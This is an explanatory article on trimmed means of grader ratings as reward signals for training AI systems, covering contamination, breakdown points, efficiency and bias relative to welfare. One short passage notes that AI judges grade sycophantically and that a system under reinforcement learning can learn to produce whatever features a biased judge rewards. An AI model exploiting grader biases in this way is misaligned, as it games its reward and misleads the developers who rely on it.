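# Trimmed means of grader ratings as a reward signal

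## How grades become a reward, and why one grade can distort an average

Developers train many AI systems, especially chatbots, on grades. A person or another AI model reads an output, such as an answer to a question, and gives it a number for quality. Training then adjusts the system to make outputs with high numbers more likely. Several graders often score the same output, since any one of them may be careless or biased, and the developer combines their grades into a single number, the reward signal, usually by averaging them. An alpha-trimmed mean drops a fixed share α of the grades at the top and the same share at the bottom, then averages the rest. This limits how far a few wrong or manipulated grades can move the reward, but it also discards some grades from people who were right about what the output did for them.

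### From several grades to one reward

The graders who score the same output form a panel. They may be people or models, and a model that grades is called a judge. Their grades enter training in one of two ways.

In the older route, developers collect grades beforehand and fit a reward model to them. This is a second network that takes a prompt and an output and predicts the grade. *HelpSteer2* (2024), an open dataset for this purpose, contains human grades for helpfulness from 0 (the response completely misses what the user wanted) to 4, with a similar scale for correctness. If the developers fit the model by least squares, its prediction moves towards the mean of the grades that similar outputs received, even if nobody wrote an averaging step. Reward models can also learn from comparisons, typically through the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that a person prefers one output to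 another depends on the difference between their rewards. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) found that the two approaches performed comparably on RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, and that combining them worked somewhat better. A Bradley–Terry model that started from a grade-predicting model scored 93.7, compared with 93.0 for the grade-predicting model alone. A comparison records which output a person prefers rather than a numerical grade, so the choice between a mean and a trimmed mean arises mainly with grades.

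The other route skips the reward model and feeds the panel's score straight into reinforcement learning. A common algorithm is GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization. For each prompt the model writes a group of outputs, and each output receives one reward r. As *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (2026) sets out, GRPO then rescales every reward against its own group:

(r − group mean) / (group standard deviation + a small constant)

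Training makes outputs with a positive result more likely and outputs with a negative result less likely, within limits on how far one step may move the model. In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), for example, a small Llama model wrote eight answers to each prompt, and a larger model graded each answer from 1 to 5. The reward was (grade − 1)/4, so a 3 became 0.5. That stage used no human preference labels. *Judging the Judges* (2026) trained a model with 4 billion parameters using rewards from single judges and from ensembles of judges.

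### Why the mean is the default

Suppose an output has quality q, and each of n graders reports q plus an error. If the errors average out to zero, the mean grade is unbiased, which means that its average over many panels is q. If the errors are also independent and each has variance σ², the mean has variance σ²/n, so the typical error of a nine-grader mean is a third of a single grader's. When the errors are normally distributed, no other unbiased way of combining the grades is more precise. According to *ROPOLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026), a study of panels of AI judges, the errors must be light-tailed (very large ones must be very rare) and centred on the truth for the mean to be the best choice.

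Averaging over more graders helps less when their errors are positively correlated. If every pair of graders has errors with correlation γ, the mean of n graders is only as precise as the mean of n/(1 + (n − 1)γ) independent graders. That number never exceeds 1/γ, so at γ = 0.5 a panel of any size is less precise than two independent graders. Correlation doesn't bias the mean as long as the errors have mean zero.

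On a bounded scale, the condition about tails holds automatically because no grade can lie further from the truth than the length of the scale. The centring condition can fail more easily, and a grader's error can still be as large as the whole scale. In the pilot phase of *IntelliAsk* (2026), a project on generating research questions, annotators put over 85% of their ratings at one end or the other of a 1-to-5 scale. That figure pools many outputs, so it does not show that the annotators disagreed about any one of them. But when graders who use only the two ends of that scale disagree, their grades differ by four points.

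The mean is also attractive because it looks neutral. Every grader gets the same weight, 1/n, and nobody has to decide whose opinion to discard. But Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter on combining preferences, treats the choice of rule as a value judgement because different rules can pick different winners from the same preferences.

### How far one grade moves the mean

Even when all grades have equal weight, a grade shifts the mean more the further it lies from the others. If one grader among n changes a grade by d, the mean changes by d/n. With five graders and a scale from 0 to 1, a grader who switches from 0 to 1 raises the mean by 0.2, while one who raises a grade by 0.1 raises the mean by 0.02.

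Francis Galton (1907) objected in *One Vote, One Value*, a letter to the journal *Nature*, that the average gives "a voting power to 'cranks' in proportion to their crankiness". He was writing about groups such as juries that have to set damages. Karl Pearson recounts in *Statistical Investigations*, a chapter of his life of Galton, that Galton preferred the median, the middle figure, because a majority would reject any other as too high or too low. In a later letter about a guessing competition with some 800 entrants, Galton (1907) noted "abnormally wide vagaries of judgment at either end of the scale" and inferred that many entrants were not experts, though he admitted that he had no facts to test this.

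A shift of 0.1 or 0.2 in a panel mean can matter in GRPO, because an output's reward counts only relative to its group, and the rewards in a group can lie close together. For example, five graders might give eight answers honest panel means of 0.50, 0.55, 0.60, 0.60, 0.65, 0.65, 0.70 and 0.75 (invented figures). The group mean is 0.625 and the standard deviation is 0.075, so the worst answer's rescaled reward is −1.67 and training makes that answer less likely. If one grader who thought the answer worth 0.25 gives it a 1 instead, its panel mean rises by 0.15 to 0.65 and the group mean rises to about 0.644. The answer's rescaled reward becomes about +0.11, so changing one of the forty grades makes training slightly favour the answer.

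If a lenient grader adds the same amount to the grades of all eight answers, every reward and the group mean rise equally, and subtracting the mean removes the shift. A grader distorts training when their grades are out of line on some answers but not on others.

### Where bad grades come from

The most ordinary errors are slips, as when a grader misreads the question, hits the wrong key or is tired at the end of a long session. Hampel (1973), in *Robust Estimation*, a survey of statistical methods that tolerate bad data, collected reports of such gross errors from engineering, medicine and the reading of seismograms, and concluded that 5–10% wrong values "seem to be the rule rather than the exception". Those figures are for measurements and the share among grades may differ, but they make it odd to assume that a panel makes no slips.

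AI judges add another source of error because a program called a parser has to find the grade in the text they write. When a judge refuses to answer or omits a field, the parser often inserts a fixed fallback such as 0. Acharya and colleagues treat these fallbacks as part of the judge's behaviour, which is reasonable because a 0 from a parser failure enters the average like any other 0. Unlike a slip, a fixed fallback always shifts the average in the same direction.

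Judges can also be biased when they work as designed. According to Acharya and colleagues, judges are known to favour long answers, answers in a certain position or text like their own, and to give grades near the maximum out of sycophancy. Such a bias recurs whenever an output has the feature that triggers it. Because reinforcement learning searches for whatever raises the reward, a system under training can learn to produce that feature. It could hardly learn to exploit random errors this way.

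A bribed or hostile grader chooses the size and direction of the error, and a plain mean shifts the most when that error is as large as possible.

The last kind is harder to call bad. *Trimming Extreme Opinions in Preference Aggregation* (Louis, Núñez and Xefteris, 2019) uses the example of an office that sets its air conditioning to the average of everyone's request. Suppose four colleagues ask for 20 degrees and a fifth would like 24. If she asks for 24, the office gets 20.8. If she asks for 30, it gets 22, which is closer to what she wants, so she has a reason to exaggerate a sincere preference. A grader who finds an answer slightly too cautious has the same reason to give it the lowest grade. That grade isn't honest by the usual definition, because it doesn't report what she thinks of the output, but she isn't being malicious. Unlike a slip or a parser failure, her grade also depends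 on how the grades are combined, and she may give a different one under another rule.

Statisticians have a standard way to describe a data set in which most values are sound and some are not, the contamination model that Peter Huber introduced in 1964. Each grade comes from a sound source with probability 1 − ε and from an arbitrary source with probability ε:

F = (1 − ε)G + εH

The developer sees grades from the mixture F = (1 − ε)G + εH, where G is the distribution of sound grades, H can be any distribution, and ε is the share of contaminated grades. If sound grades average g and bad ones average h, the mean of the mixture is g + ε(h − g). For example, suppose an answer deserves a 3 on a scale from 0 to 4, but a tenth of the grades are parser failures recorded as 0. The expected mean is then 2.7 for a panel of any size. Adding graders reduces the scatter around 2.7 but doesn't reduce the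 bias.

Acharya and colleagues apply Huber's model to panels of AI judges and prove that any contamination, however small, can bias the mean without limit. Their proof assumes that a bad grade can take any value, including values far off the scale. If the software rejects grades outside the scale, the bias cannot exceed ε times the length of the scale. But a much smaller shift can reverse the direction of training, as the eight answers above show.

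Huber's model describes a majority of sound values mixed with a minority of arbitrary ones. It fits exaggeration badly because everyone on a panel may have a reason to exaggerate at the same time.

### Error or real difference

The contamination model also assumes that each output has one correct grade, and that the sound graders' ratings scatter around it. This is plausible for some outputs. A proof is either valid or has a gap, so if nine graders accept it and a tenth does not, someone has made a mistake. Under this assumption, disagreement is error, and the task is to estimate the correct grade from noisy ratings.

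For other outputs, the graders disagree because the output is good for some people and bad for others. Suppose an answer suggests a dinner recipe without mentioning that it contains nuts. Nine graders find the answer useful and give it 0.8. The tenth has a nut allergy and gives it 0, and all ten grades are right for the people who gave them.

The mean of these ten grades is 0.72, or 0.80 without the highest and lowest grades. The higher figure is better if the tenth grader hit the wrong key, but 0.72 is better if one in ten of the people who will read the answer has the allergy. We can't tell from the grades alone which is the case.

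The estimand of a statistic is the population quantity it converges to as the sample grows; for the mean, this is the population's average grade. Welfare is how good an output is for the people it affects, averaged over all of them. The mean's estimand is welfare when the graders grade honestly on a common scale, judge the output by what it does for them, and are a random sample of those affected. These conditions are demanding, and the last fails whenever the panel consists of hired annotators or models. Stanford's chapter gives a reason to doubt even the grades of the right people: someone may pick the crisps every time they are on offer and still be better off without them. But under the second reading the mean at least estimates the right quantity, while a rule that discards the extreme grades estimates a different one.

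Hampel, an advocate of robust methods, argued against defenders of the mean that it is a fallacy to suppose that one always wants the expected value of the observations, "however wrong they be". But he also said that robust methods do not apply when the members of a population really do differ widely in some characteristic and one wants its average, and he gave income as an example.

Data on agreement do not show whether graders differ because some are careless or because they have different needs. *Poolwise* (2026) measured how well one annotator's ratings in HelpSteer2 match those of the others, and reports a reliability of 0.62 for helpfulness, 0.63 for correctness and 0.26 for coherence. Either cause could produce low agreement, which also arises when nearly all outputs deserve the same grade, because the remaining variation is then mostly noise. Most real panels probably combine error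 with real differences, in proportions that nobody has measured.

### Where trimming came from

The trimmed mean is much older than machine learning. Hampel traces it to an anonymous article of 1821 and remarks that people far from professional statistics also use it, sensibly in his view. Its theory grew out of the discovery, in work at Princeton that John Tukey surveyed in 1960, that very little contamination can spoil the mean. Tukey mixed normal data with up to 10% of values from a normal curve three times as wide, a mild disturbance that adds no bias. At 10%, the efficiency of the mean fell to about 70%, so it needed ten observations to match the precision of a fully efficient estimator with seven. A mean trimmed by 6% kept an efficiency above about 95% over the whole range.

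Judged sports use a trimmed mean when a panel scores one performance, which is close to the first reading. In figure skating, under International Skating Union (ISU) rules, up to nine judges score each element, and the result is the average of their scores without the highest and the lowest.

Finance offers a less comfortable precedent in LIBOR, for decades a leading benchmark for the interest rates at which banks lend to each other. According to the *USD LIBOR Output Statement* from IBA, the benchmark's administrator, the calculation left out the highest and lowest quarters of the banks' submissions and averaged the rest. IBA's *Statement of Compliance with the EU Benchmarks Regulation* gives the purpose as "to remove outliers". But a bank without enough recent transactions had to submit the rate at which it could itself borrow, so a high submission could be an accurate report from a bank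 that lenders trusted less. Trimming also did not stop banks from manipulating the rate. After the scandal broke in 2012, an official British review recommended criminal sanctions for manipulating such benchmarks.

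## How trimming works and how far bad grades can still move the result

To compute an α-trimmed mean, a developer sorts the n grades of a panel from lowest to highest, x(1) ≤ x(2) ≤ … ≤ x(n), multiplies n by α and rounds down to a whole number g. The rule drops the g lowest and the g highest grades and averages the n − 2g that remain:

T = [x(g+1) + x(g+2) + … + x(n−g)] / (n − 2g), where g = ⌊αn⌋

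With α = 0, the trimmed mean is the ordinary mean. Dropping one grade at each end gives the Olympic mean, named after the practice in judged sports. An α of 0.25 keeps roughly the middle half of the grades and gives the interquartile mean. As α approaches one half, only the middle one or two grades remain, and their average is the median. *Alpha-Trimmed Mean*, a page by the statistical software maker JMP, describes the rule as a tradeoff between the mean and the median.

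Rounding matters in small panels. At α = 0.1, nine graders give αn = 0.9, which rounds down to g = 0, so no grades are dropped and the trimmed mean is the plain mean. A 10% rule drops grades only when there are at least ten graders. With three or four graders, dropping one grade at each end already gives the median. A developer with a small panel therefore does better to choose g directly than α.

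A second version of the rule avoids the jumps. Hampel defines the trimmed mean for any distribution F of grades, finite or not, as

T(F) = (1 / (1 − 2α)) × the integral of F⁻¹(t) from t = α to t = 1 − α

where F⁻¹(t) is the grade that cuts off the lowest share t of the distribution. Applied to five grades with α = 0.1, this formula gives the lowest and highest grades half weight, so the result is (0.5x(1) + x(2) + x(3) + x(4) + 0.5x(5))/4. An extreme grade then has a weight of 0.125 instead of the 0.2 it has in the mean. That weakens a planted grade without removing it. The two versions agree when αn is a whole number, and they converge as panels grow.

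If three graders tie at 8 and the rule has to drop one of their grades, the result is the same whichever one it drops. The choice matters only if the developer also wants to record whose grades counted, for example to pay graders or find unreliable ones.

A trimmed mean drops grades by rank, regardless of how far they lie from the rest. Hampel distinguishes it from procedures that reject outliers, which first test whether a value looks wrong. If ten graders all give grades between 6.9 and 7.1, trimming 10% from each end still removes the highest and lowest. Trimming therefore discards honest grades even from a panel with no bad ones, and the developer never has to define what counts as suspicious.

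### What planted grades can do

Suppose ten graders score an answer from 0 to 10 and give it 0, 6, 6, 7, 7, 7, 8, 8, 8 and 9, where the 0 comes from a hostile grader. The mean is 6.6. A 10% trimmed mean drops the lowest and highest grades, the 0 and the 9, and averages the other eight to get 7.125. The nine honest grades average 7.33, so trimming reduces the error caused by the hostile grade from 0.73 points to 0.21.

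If a second hostile grader replaces one of the 6s with a 0, the mean falls to 6.0 and the 10% trimmed mean to 6.375. The 10% trim drops only one of the two zeros, and the other makes up one eighth of the average. Trimming two grades at each end would give 7.17. The median is 7 with one zero or two.

With at most g bad grades, the trimmed mean always stays between the lowest and highest honest grades. If a grade above the highest honest one remained after trimming, it would be bad, and so would the g grades dropped from the top, since they are at least as high. That would make g + 1 bad grades, but there are at most g. The same argument applies at the bottom, so all the remaining grades, and therefore their average, lie within the honest range.

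Bad graders can still move the result within that range, but only by a limited amount. Let b of the n grades be bad, with b no larger than g. If all b are very low, the rule drops them together with the g − b lowest honest grades and the g highest honest grades. If all b are very high, it drops them together with the g lowest honest grades and the g − b highest. Either way, the result is the average of n − 2g consecutive grades in the sorted list of honest grades, and the bad graders can shift where this group starts by at most b places. In the example, the planted 0 already brings the result down to its lower limit of 7.125, the average of the eight lowest honest grades. The upper limit is 7.5, the average of the eight highest.

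With g + 1 bad grades the guarantee no longer holds, because at least one of them can remain after trimming. On an unbounded scale, that one grade can produce any result. Two planted grades of −1,000 among the ten would drag the 10% trimmed mean to about −119. The breakdown point of the trimmed mean is therefore (g + 1)/n, which approaches α in large panels, while that of the mean is 1/n, which approaches zero. On a bounded scale no aggregate can move arbitrarily far, so breakdown there means leaving the range of the honest grades. For example, a single planted 0 among nine honest 7s lowers the mean to 6.3.

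Among trimmed means, the median has the highest breakdown point, about one half. Acharya and colleagues point out that no rule can do better, because a corrupted majority can imitate any set of honest grades. They also note that the threshold is coarse in small panels. With three judges, the median they study tolerates one bad judge but fails with two, whatever the average failure rate.

This last point affects the choice of α, because the guarantee depends on the number of bad grades in a given panel, while a developer usually knows at best their average share. Suppose each grade is bad with probability 0.1, independently of the others, and α is 0.1. The guarantee then fails in 26% of panels of ten, which have two or more bad grades, and in about 42% of panels of a hundred, which have more than ten. The excess is usually small in the larger panels, and a few bad grades among the eighty left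 after trimming do limited damage. But a developer who wants the guarantee to hold nearly always must trim more than the expected share. With α = 0.2 and a hundred graders, it fails in fewer than one panel in a thousand.

Acharya and colleagues list the need to know what share of the grades is contaminated as a drawback of trimming. They discuss a version that drops the grades farthest from the current estimate, but their reasoning also applies to the trimmed mean. Trimming too little leaves bias in the result, and trimming too much adds variance.

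### Why a dropped grade still has some pull

A grade can affect the trimmed mean even if the rule drops it. In the example, the rule dropped the planted 0 instead of an honest 6, and keeping the 6 lowered the trimmed mean.

Suppose the nine honest grades stay fixed and the tenth grade, x, varies. If x is 6 or lower, trimming removes x and the 9, and the result is 7.125. If x is between 6 and 9, it is kept and the result is (51 + x)/8. If x is 9 or higher, the result is 7.5. The tenth grader can therefore move the trimmed mean by at most 0.375 points, compared with a full point for the ordinary mean, which ranges from 6.6 to 7.6. Between 6 and 9, however, the grader has slightly more influence with trimming than without it, because each extra point raises the trimmed mean by one eighth of a point and the ordinary mean by one tenth.

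Statisticians describe this pattern with the influence function. It gives the effect of adding a very small share t of grades at the value x to a large population of grades, divided by t. For the mean it is x − μ, where μ is the population mean, and it grows without limit as x moves away. For the trimmed mean, let a and b be the grades that cut off the lowest and highest share α of the population. Let W be the average after every grade below a has moved up to a and every grade above b has moved down to b. Statisticians call W the Winsorised mean. The influence function is then

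- (a − W)/(1 − 2α) for x below a,
- (x − W)/(1 − 2α) for x between a and b,
- (b − W)/(1 − 2α) for x above b.

A grade below the cut-off a or above the cut-off b still influences the result, exactly as much as a grade at that cut-off would. If 9 and 10 both lie above b, a grader who wants to push the result up can give either with the same effect.

The distance from the cut-off to the centre therefore limits how far a hostile grader can move the result, and the honest grades determine that distance. Suppose five graders give honest grades of 0.25, 0.55, 0.55, 0.55 and 0.60 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the first grader switches from 0.25 to 1, the mean rises from 0.50 to 0.65. The Olympic mean rises only from 0.55 to about 0.567 because the other four graders nearly agree, so trimming removes nearly nine tenths of the shift. If the honest grades are instead 0.25, 0.40, 0.50, 0.60 and 0.75, the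 same switch again raises the mean by 0.15, but the Olympic mean rises from 0.50 to about 0.617, so trimming removes less than a quarter of the shift.

Under the mean, a lenient grader who adds the same amount to her grade for every answer in a group does not affect GRPO. Under trimming, she can affect it, because the shift in the result depends on where her grade falls among the others. Suppose two colleagues give answer A a 4 and an 8 and answer B a 3 and a 5, while she thinks A deserves a 5 and B a 6. Both medians are 5. If she adds two points to each of her grades, A's median rises to 7 while B's stays at 5, so A now scores higher. A's mean is one point higher than B's both before and after the change.

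The result can depend on whether a developer trims before or after adding up several criteria. Suppose three graders rate helpfulness and correctness from 0 to 4 and give the pairs (0, 4), (4, 0) and (4, 4). Trimming the highest and lowest of three grades leaves the median, which is 4 for each criterion, so the total is 8. If the developer first adds up each grader's two grades, the totals are 4, 4 and 8, and their median is 4. Without trimming, the mean total is 5.33 in either order.

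### The cost in precision when all grades are sound

If no grade is bad, trimming loses information. The usual measure of the loss is efficiency, the variance of the best available estimator divided by the variance of the one in use. An efficiency of 94% means that 100 graders with trimming are about as informative as 94 without it. In a large panel of n independent graders, the variance of the trimmed mean is approximately the average squared influence divided by n, so the influence function also gives the efficiency.

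The table compares the trimmed mean with the plain mean for two distributions of honest grades. Its figures hold for large panels.

| Trimming at each end | Efficiency, normal grades | Efficiency, grades spread evenly over an interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (mean) | 100% | 100% |
| 5% | 97% | 83% |
| 10% | 94% | 71% |
| 20% | 87% | 56% |
| 25% (interquartile mean) | 84% | 50% |
| 40% | 72% | 38% |
| Median | 64% | 33% |

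When ratings are normally distributed, light trimming loses very little efficiency compared with the plain mean. The loss is larger for small panels because each grader makes up a larger share of the panel. The Olympic mean of five graders has an efficiency of 88%, and the median of three has 74%.

The last column follows the formula 1/(1 + 4α). Evenly spread grades have no long, noisy tails to trim, and their extremes carry much of the information about the centre. Grades on a bounded scale can be closer to an even spread than to a normal curve when graders use the whole scale. A 10% rule then reduces precision as much as removing 29% of the panel would, which is a substantial expense if the graders are paid experts.

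The comparison reverses when tails are longer than normal. Hampel reports that Harold Jeffreys analyzed nine long series of careful measurements and found that their errors followed t-distributions with about 5 to 9 degrees of freedom, which have moderately heavy tails. The mean has an efficiency of only 80% to 93% on such data. In Tukey's mixture of normal curves, the mean did worse than even the median once contamination reached 10%. But these were physical measurements on open scales, and a grader limited to scores from 0 to 10 cannot produce the errors that make the mean perform badly there.

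### A guarantee against an informed adversary

The proof about the honest range doesn't show how close the trimmed mean comes to the average of the honest population. Lugosi and Mendelson (2019) prove a bound on that distance in *Robust multivariate mean estimation* (published in the *Annals of Statistics* in 2021). Their theorem covers a variant of the trimmed mean that splits the grades into two halves and pulls extreme grades inwards instead of dropping them.

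The sample consists of 2N independent draws from a distribution with mean μ and finite variance σ². An adversary who knows the rule inspects the sample and can change up to 2εN of the values in any way. This assumption is harsher than Huber's model, in which bad values arrive at random. The developer picks a failure probability δ and proceeds as follows.

1. Compute the clipping share s = 8ε + 12 log(4/δ)/N, using the natural logarithm.
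2. Sort the N values in one half, and read off the value at position sN from the bottom and the value at position (1 − s)N. These are the cut-offs.
3. In the other half, raise every value below the lower cut-off to that cut-off, and lower every value above the upper cut-off in the same way. Average all N values.

Except with probability δ, the error of the result is then at most

C × σ × (√ε + √(log(4/δ)/N))

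for a constant C that does not depend on the distribution. The developer need not know ε exactly, since an upper limit on it will do, with that limit in place of ε in the bound.

The proof depends on splitting the sample into two halves. The clipping share is several times ε, so the half that sets the cut-offs very probably contains more extreme honest values than the adversary can corrupt. Each cut-off then falls between two fixed quantiles of the honest distribution, even if the adversary corrupts only values in that half. The exact cut-offs can still depend on the values in the other half, because the adversary has seen the whole sample. The proof therefore clips the other half's honest values at the fixed quantiles, which don't depend on the sample, and applies standard bounds for averages of independent, bounded quantities. At most 2εN values in that half are corrupt, and clipping limits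 how far each of them can shift the average.

The term with N is ordinary sampling error, which shrinks as the panel grows and depends on the failure probability δ only through a logarithm. If we know only that the variance is finite, the corresponding error for the plain mean is of order σ/√(δN). At δ = 0.001, the plain mean's factor 1/√δ is about 32, while the trimmed mean's factor √log(4/δ) is about 2.9. This advantage comes from heavy-tailed distributions, so it largely disappears when ratings are on a bounded scale.

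The term σ√ε comes from the corrupted ratings, and adding graders does not reduce it. Lugosi and Mendelson show that no other estimator can improve on it by more than a constant factor. In their example, a distribution is zero most of the time and takes the values σ/√ε and −σ/√ε with probability ε/2 each. With ε = 0.04, 2% of honest values lie five standard deviations above the mean and 2% lie five below. If an adversary replaces the high values with zeros, the sample looks just like a clean one from a distribution without high values, whose mean is 0.1σ lower, so no estimator can tell from the data which mean is correct. When the honest values have tails as light as those of a normal distribution, the term shrinks to the order of σε√log(1/ε), which at ε = 0.04 is about 0.07σ instead of 0.2σ.

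The theorem describes how errors scale, but its constants are too large for the panels that developers use. The clipping share has to stay below one half, or the lower cut-off would pass the upper one. At δ = 0.05, this takes more than 210 grades for a single output even with no contamination, and more than 1,050 with a contamination share of 5%. The same requirement limits the contamination share ε to less than one sixteenth. *Robust Q-Learning under Corrupted Rewards* (Maity and Mitra, 2024) states this condition when it uses the theorem to protect a reinforcement learning algorithm. Lugosi and Mendelson also give a version with an explicit constant, 10σ√s, where s is the clipping share. This is smaller than one standard deviation only if s is below 0.01, which requires a contamination share below about one in 800.

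For a panel of five or ten, the theorem therefore gives a reason to expect trimming to behave sensibly, but the only usable guarantee comes from the elementary argument about the honest range. The theorem also does not cover the simple rule that drops grades without splitting the sample. Lugosi and Mendelson cite a proof by Oliveira and Orenstein that this rule achieves the same kind of sampling error when the data are heavy-tailed but uncorrupted.

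### What changes on a bounded scale

Most of this theory was developed for measurements that can be wrong by any amount. On a rating scale of length L, a share ε of bad grades can bias even the untrimmed mean by at most εL. Whether trimming improves on the mean depends on how widely the honest graders disagree.

Suppose honest grades are spread evenly from 0 to 10, in a panel so large that sampling error is negligible, and a tenth of all grades are planted 10s. The planted grades raise the mean from 5 to 5.5. Trimming 10% from each end removes all the planted grades at the top and an equal number of honest low grades at the bottom. The remaining grades are spread evenly from 1.11 to 10 and average 5.56, so the trimmed mean moves slightly further from 5 than the ordinary mean does.

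If the honest grades spread evenly from 6 to 8 instead, the planted 10s raise the mean by 0.30, from 7 to 7.3. The grades left after trimming run from 6.22 to 8 and average 7.11, a rise of 0.11.

In general, if honest grades are spread evenly over a width w and a share ε of all grades is planted at the top of the scale, the trimmed mean rises by εw/(2(1 − ε)), as long as α is at least ε. The ordinary mean rises by ε times the distance from the honest average to the top of the scale. The shift in the trimmed mean therefore depends on the spread of the honest grades rather than their distance from the planted ones. Trimming is clearly better when honest graders agree closely and their grades leave an attacker room to plant much higher or lower ones.

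The formula for the trimmed mean does not contain α, so once the rule trims at least as much as the contamination share, heavier trimming gives no further protection against this attack. Even the median moves by the same 0.56 or 0.11. But trimming too little lets the attack move the result much further. If the planted share in the narrow case doubles to 20% and the rule still trims 10%, the trimmed mean rises by 0.48 instead of 0.11, close to the mean's rise of 0.60. Trimming 25% would limit the rise to 0.25.

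Evenly spread grades are a fairly mild case. When honest graders split into two camps, trimming can make the distortion much larger, as the last row of this table shows. Each figure is the rise in the result, on a scale from 0 to 10, when planted 10s make up a tenth of the grades.

| Honest grades | Mean | 10% trimmed | 25% trimmed | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spread from 6 to 8 | 0.30 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
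| Evenly spread from 0 to 10 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 52% zeros, 48% tens | 0.52 | 0.65 | 1.04 | 10 |

In the divided panel, the planted grades change which side has the majority, so the median moves from one end of the scale to the other. The result is still guaranteed to stay within the range of the honest grades, but that range covers the whole scale, so the guarantee doesn't limit the result.

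If b of the n graders change their grades, the sum of the middle n − 2g grades changes by at most bL, so the trimmed mean changes by at most bL/(n − 2g). The mean changes by at most bL/n. When the share of changed grades is ε, these limits are εL/(1 − 2α) and εL. The mean therefore has the better worst case on a bounded scale, and choosing to trim assumes that the honest graders will mostly agree.

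### Yes/no votes

The worst case is common when graders only vote yes or no, for example on whether an answer is correct. If a yes counts as 1 and a no as 0, the mean is p, the share of yes votes.

Sorted, the n votes are n(1 − p) zeros followed by np ones. Trimming removes αn votes from each end. If p lies between α and 1 − α, the votes removed at the bottom are all zeros and those at the top are all ones. Then np − αn ones remain among n(1 − 2α) votes, and the trimmed mean is

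T = (p − α)/(1 − 2α)

If p is below α, trimming removes every yes vote and T is 0. If p is above 1 − α, it removes every no vote and T is 1.

Between these ends, a change in the share of yes votes moves the trimmed mean 1/(1 − 2α) times as much as it moves the mean. The factor is 1.25 at α = 0.1, 2 at α = 0.25 and 5 at α = 0.4. If 5% of the voters on an evenly split panel switch from no to yes, the mean rises from 0.50 to 0.55, the interquartile mean (α = 0.25) to 0.60 and the 40% trimmed mean to 0.75. The median is a majority vote, so a single voter can switch the result from 0 to 1.

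Outside that middle range, votes don't affect the reward. Under a 25% rule, an answer that 5% of the panel approves and one that 20% approves both get a reward of 0, so training doesn't favor the second.

The corners at p = α and p = 1 − α also cause a statistical problem. Stigler (1973), in *The Asymptotic Distribution of the Trimmed Mean*, proved that the errors of a trimmed mean approach a normal distribution only if the population percentiles at the cut-offs are uniquely defined. If exactly a tenth of all possible voters would say yes and the rule trims 10%, the 90th percentile is not uniquely defined, since it could be any number from 0 to 1. The population value of T is then 0, but random panels of ten voters give an average of about 0.04, because panels with more yes votes than expected produce a positive result and those with fewer cannot produce a negative one to compensate. The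 same can happen on any coarse scale, such as whole numbers from 1 to 5, when a cut-off falls exactly between two grades. Stigler warned of severely biased inferences in some situations, and the remedies he discussed included "smoothly" trimmed means.

The trimmed mean T never falls when the share of yes votes p rises, so trimming yes/no votes cannot undo an attack on the ranking of two answers. If planted votes give the worse answer a larger share of yes votes than the better one, its trimmed mean will be at least as high. When every answer in a group has a share of yes votes between α and 1 − α, trimming also leaves the rescaled rewards in GRPO almost unchanged. In that range T is a linear function of p, and GRPO cancels the linear stretching almost exactly by subtracting the group mean and dividing by the standard deviation.

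## What the trimmed mean measures and how it departs from welfare

As a panel grows, its trimmed mean converges to T, the value that Hampel's formula gives for the whole population of possible grades. This estimand is the average of the quantile function Q(t) over the ranks t from α to 1 − α, where Q(t) is the grade that cuts off the lowest share t of the population.

If everyone an output affects graded it honestly and the grades were sorted from lowest to highest, T with α = 0.1 would be the average of the middle 80% of grades, while welfare would be the average of all of them. *Finite-sample properties of the trimmed mean* (Oliveira, Orenstein and Rico, 2025) defines the population trimmed mean the same way, but also allows different shares to be trimmed from the two ends. *Beyond the Best* (2022), a paper on estimating features of an unknown distribution, proves that the trimmed mean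 of a large enough sample is close to T when the distribution is smooth near the cut-offs.

If the distribution is symmetric, T equals the mean μ for every α. The grades at ranks t and 1 − t then lie equally far from μ on opposite sides, so trimming removes them in pairs that average μ. Under skew the pairs no longer balance. Let "low" be the average grade of the lowest share α and "high" that of the highest share α. Since μ = (1 − 2α)T + α × low + α × high, the gap is

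T − μ = α × [(μ − low) − (high − μ)] / (1 − 2α)

The trimmed mean is higher than welfare when the lowest ratings fall further below the average than the highest ratings rise above it.

On a bounded scale, training makes this kind of skew more likely. If an output averages 9 out of 10, no grade can be more than one point above the average, but a grade can be nine points below it. A 10% trim can then understate welfare by at most 0.11 points and overstate it by as much as a full point. Since training favors outputs with high grades, it mostly produces outputs for which trimming tends to overstate welfare.

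Adding graders brings the panel's result closer to T but does not change the distance from T to μ. Econometricians face the same problem when they trim extreme outcomes to estimate a treatment effect. *Heavy Tail Robust Estimation and Inference for Average Treatment Effects* (2024) notes that symmetric trimming of an asymmetric variable leaves a bias even with unlimited data.

### How large the gap can be

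The standard deviation σ of the grades limits the gap. To see how, give each place in the line a weight w(t), equal to 1/(1 − 2α) in the middle and 0 in the two tails. These weights average 1, and T is the average of w(t) × Q(t). Because w(t) − 1 averages zero, we can subtract μ from every grade without changing the result:

T − μ = the average of (w(t) − 1) × (Q(t) − μ)

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the product of the two root-mean-square values. For Q(t) − μ that value is σ. For w(t) − 1, the mean square is

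(1 − 2α) × (2α/(1 − 2α))² + 2α × 1 = 2α/(1 − 2α)

so the distance between T and μ is at most σ√(2α/(1 − 2α)). At α = 0.1 this is half a standard deviation, and at α = 0.25 a whole one. Oliveira and colleagues prove a more general result that also covers distributions with infinite variance. When only the variance is known, it gives σ√(2α)/(1 − 2α), which is somewhat looser (0.56 standard deviations at α = 0.1).

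No real distribution reaches the Cauchy–Schwarz bound, because the grades in both tails would have to lie on the same side of the mean. A small change to the argument gives a limit that some distributions do reach. Dropping only the lowest share α of grades leaves an average at least as high as T, because the top grades are kept. Repeating the calculation for that average, with weight 1/(1 − α) on everything above the lowest share, shows that T can exceed the mean by at most σ√(α/(1 − α)), or a third of a standard deviation at α = 0.1. T can fall below the mean by at most the same amount. Li (2024), in *Robust estimations from distribution structures*, credits Danielak and Rychlik (2003) with work on exact bounds for the trimmed mean, and reports that the corresponding bounds for the Winsorised mean are smaller.

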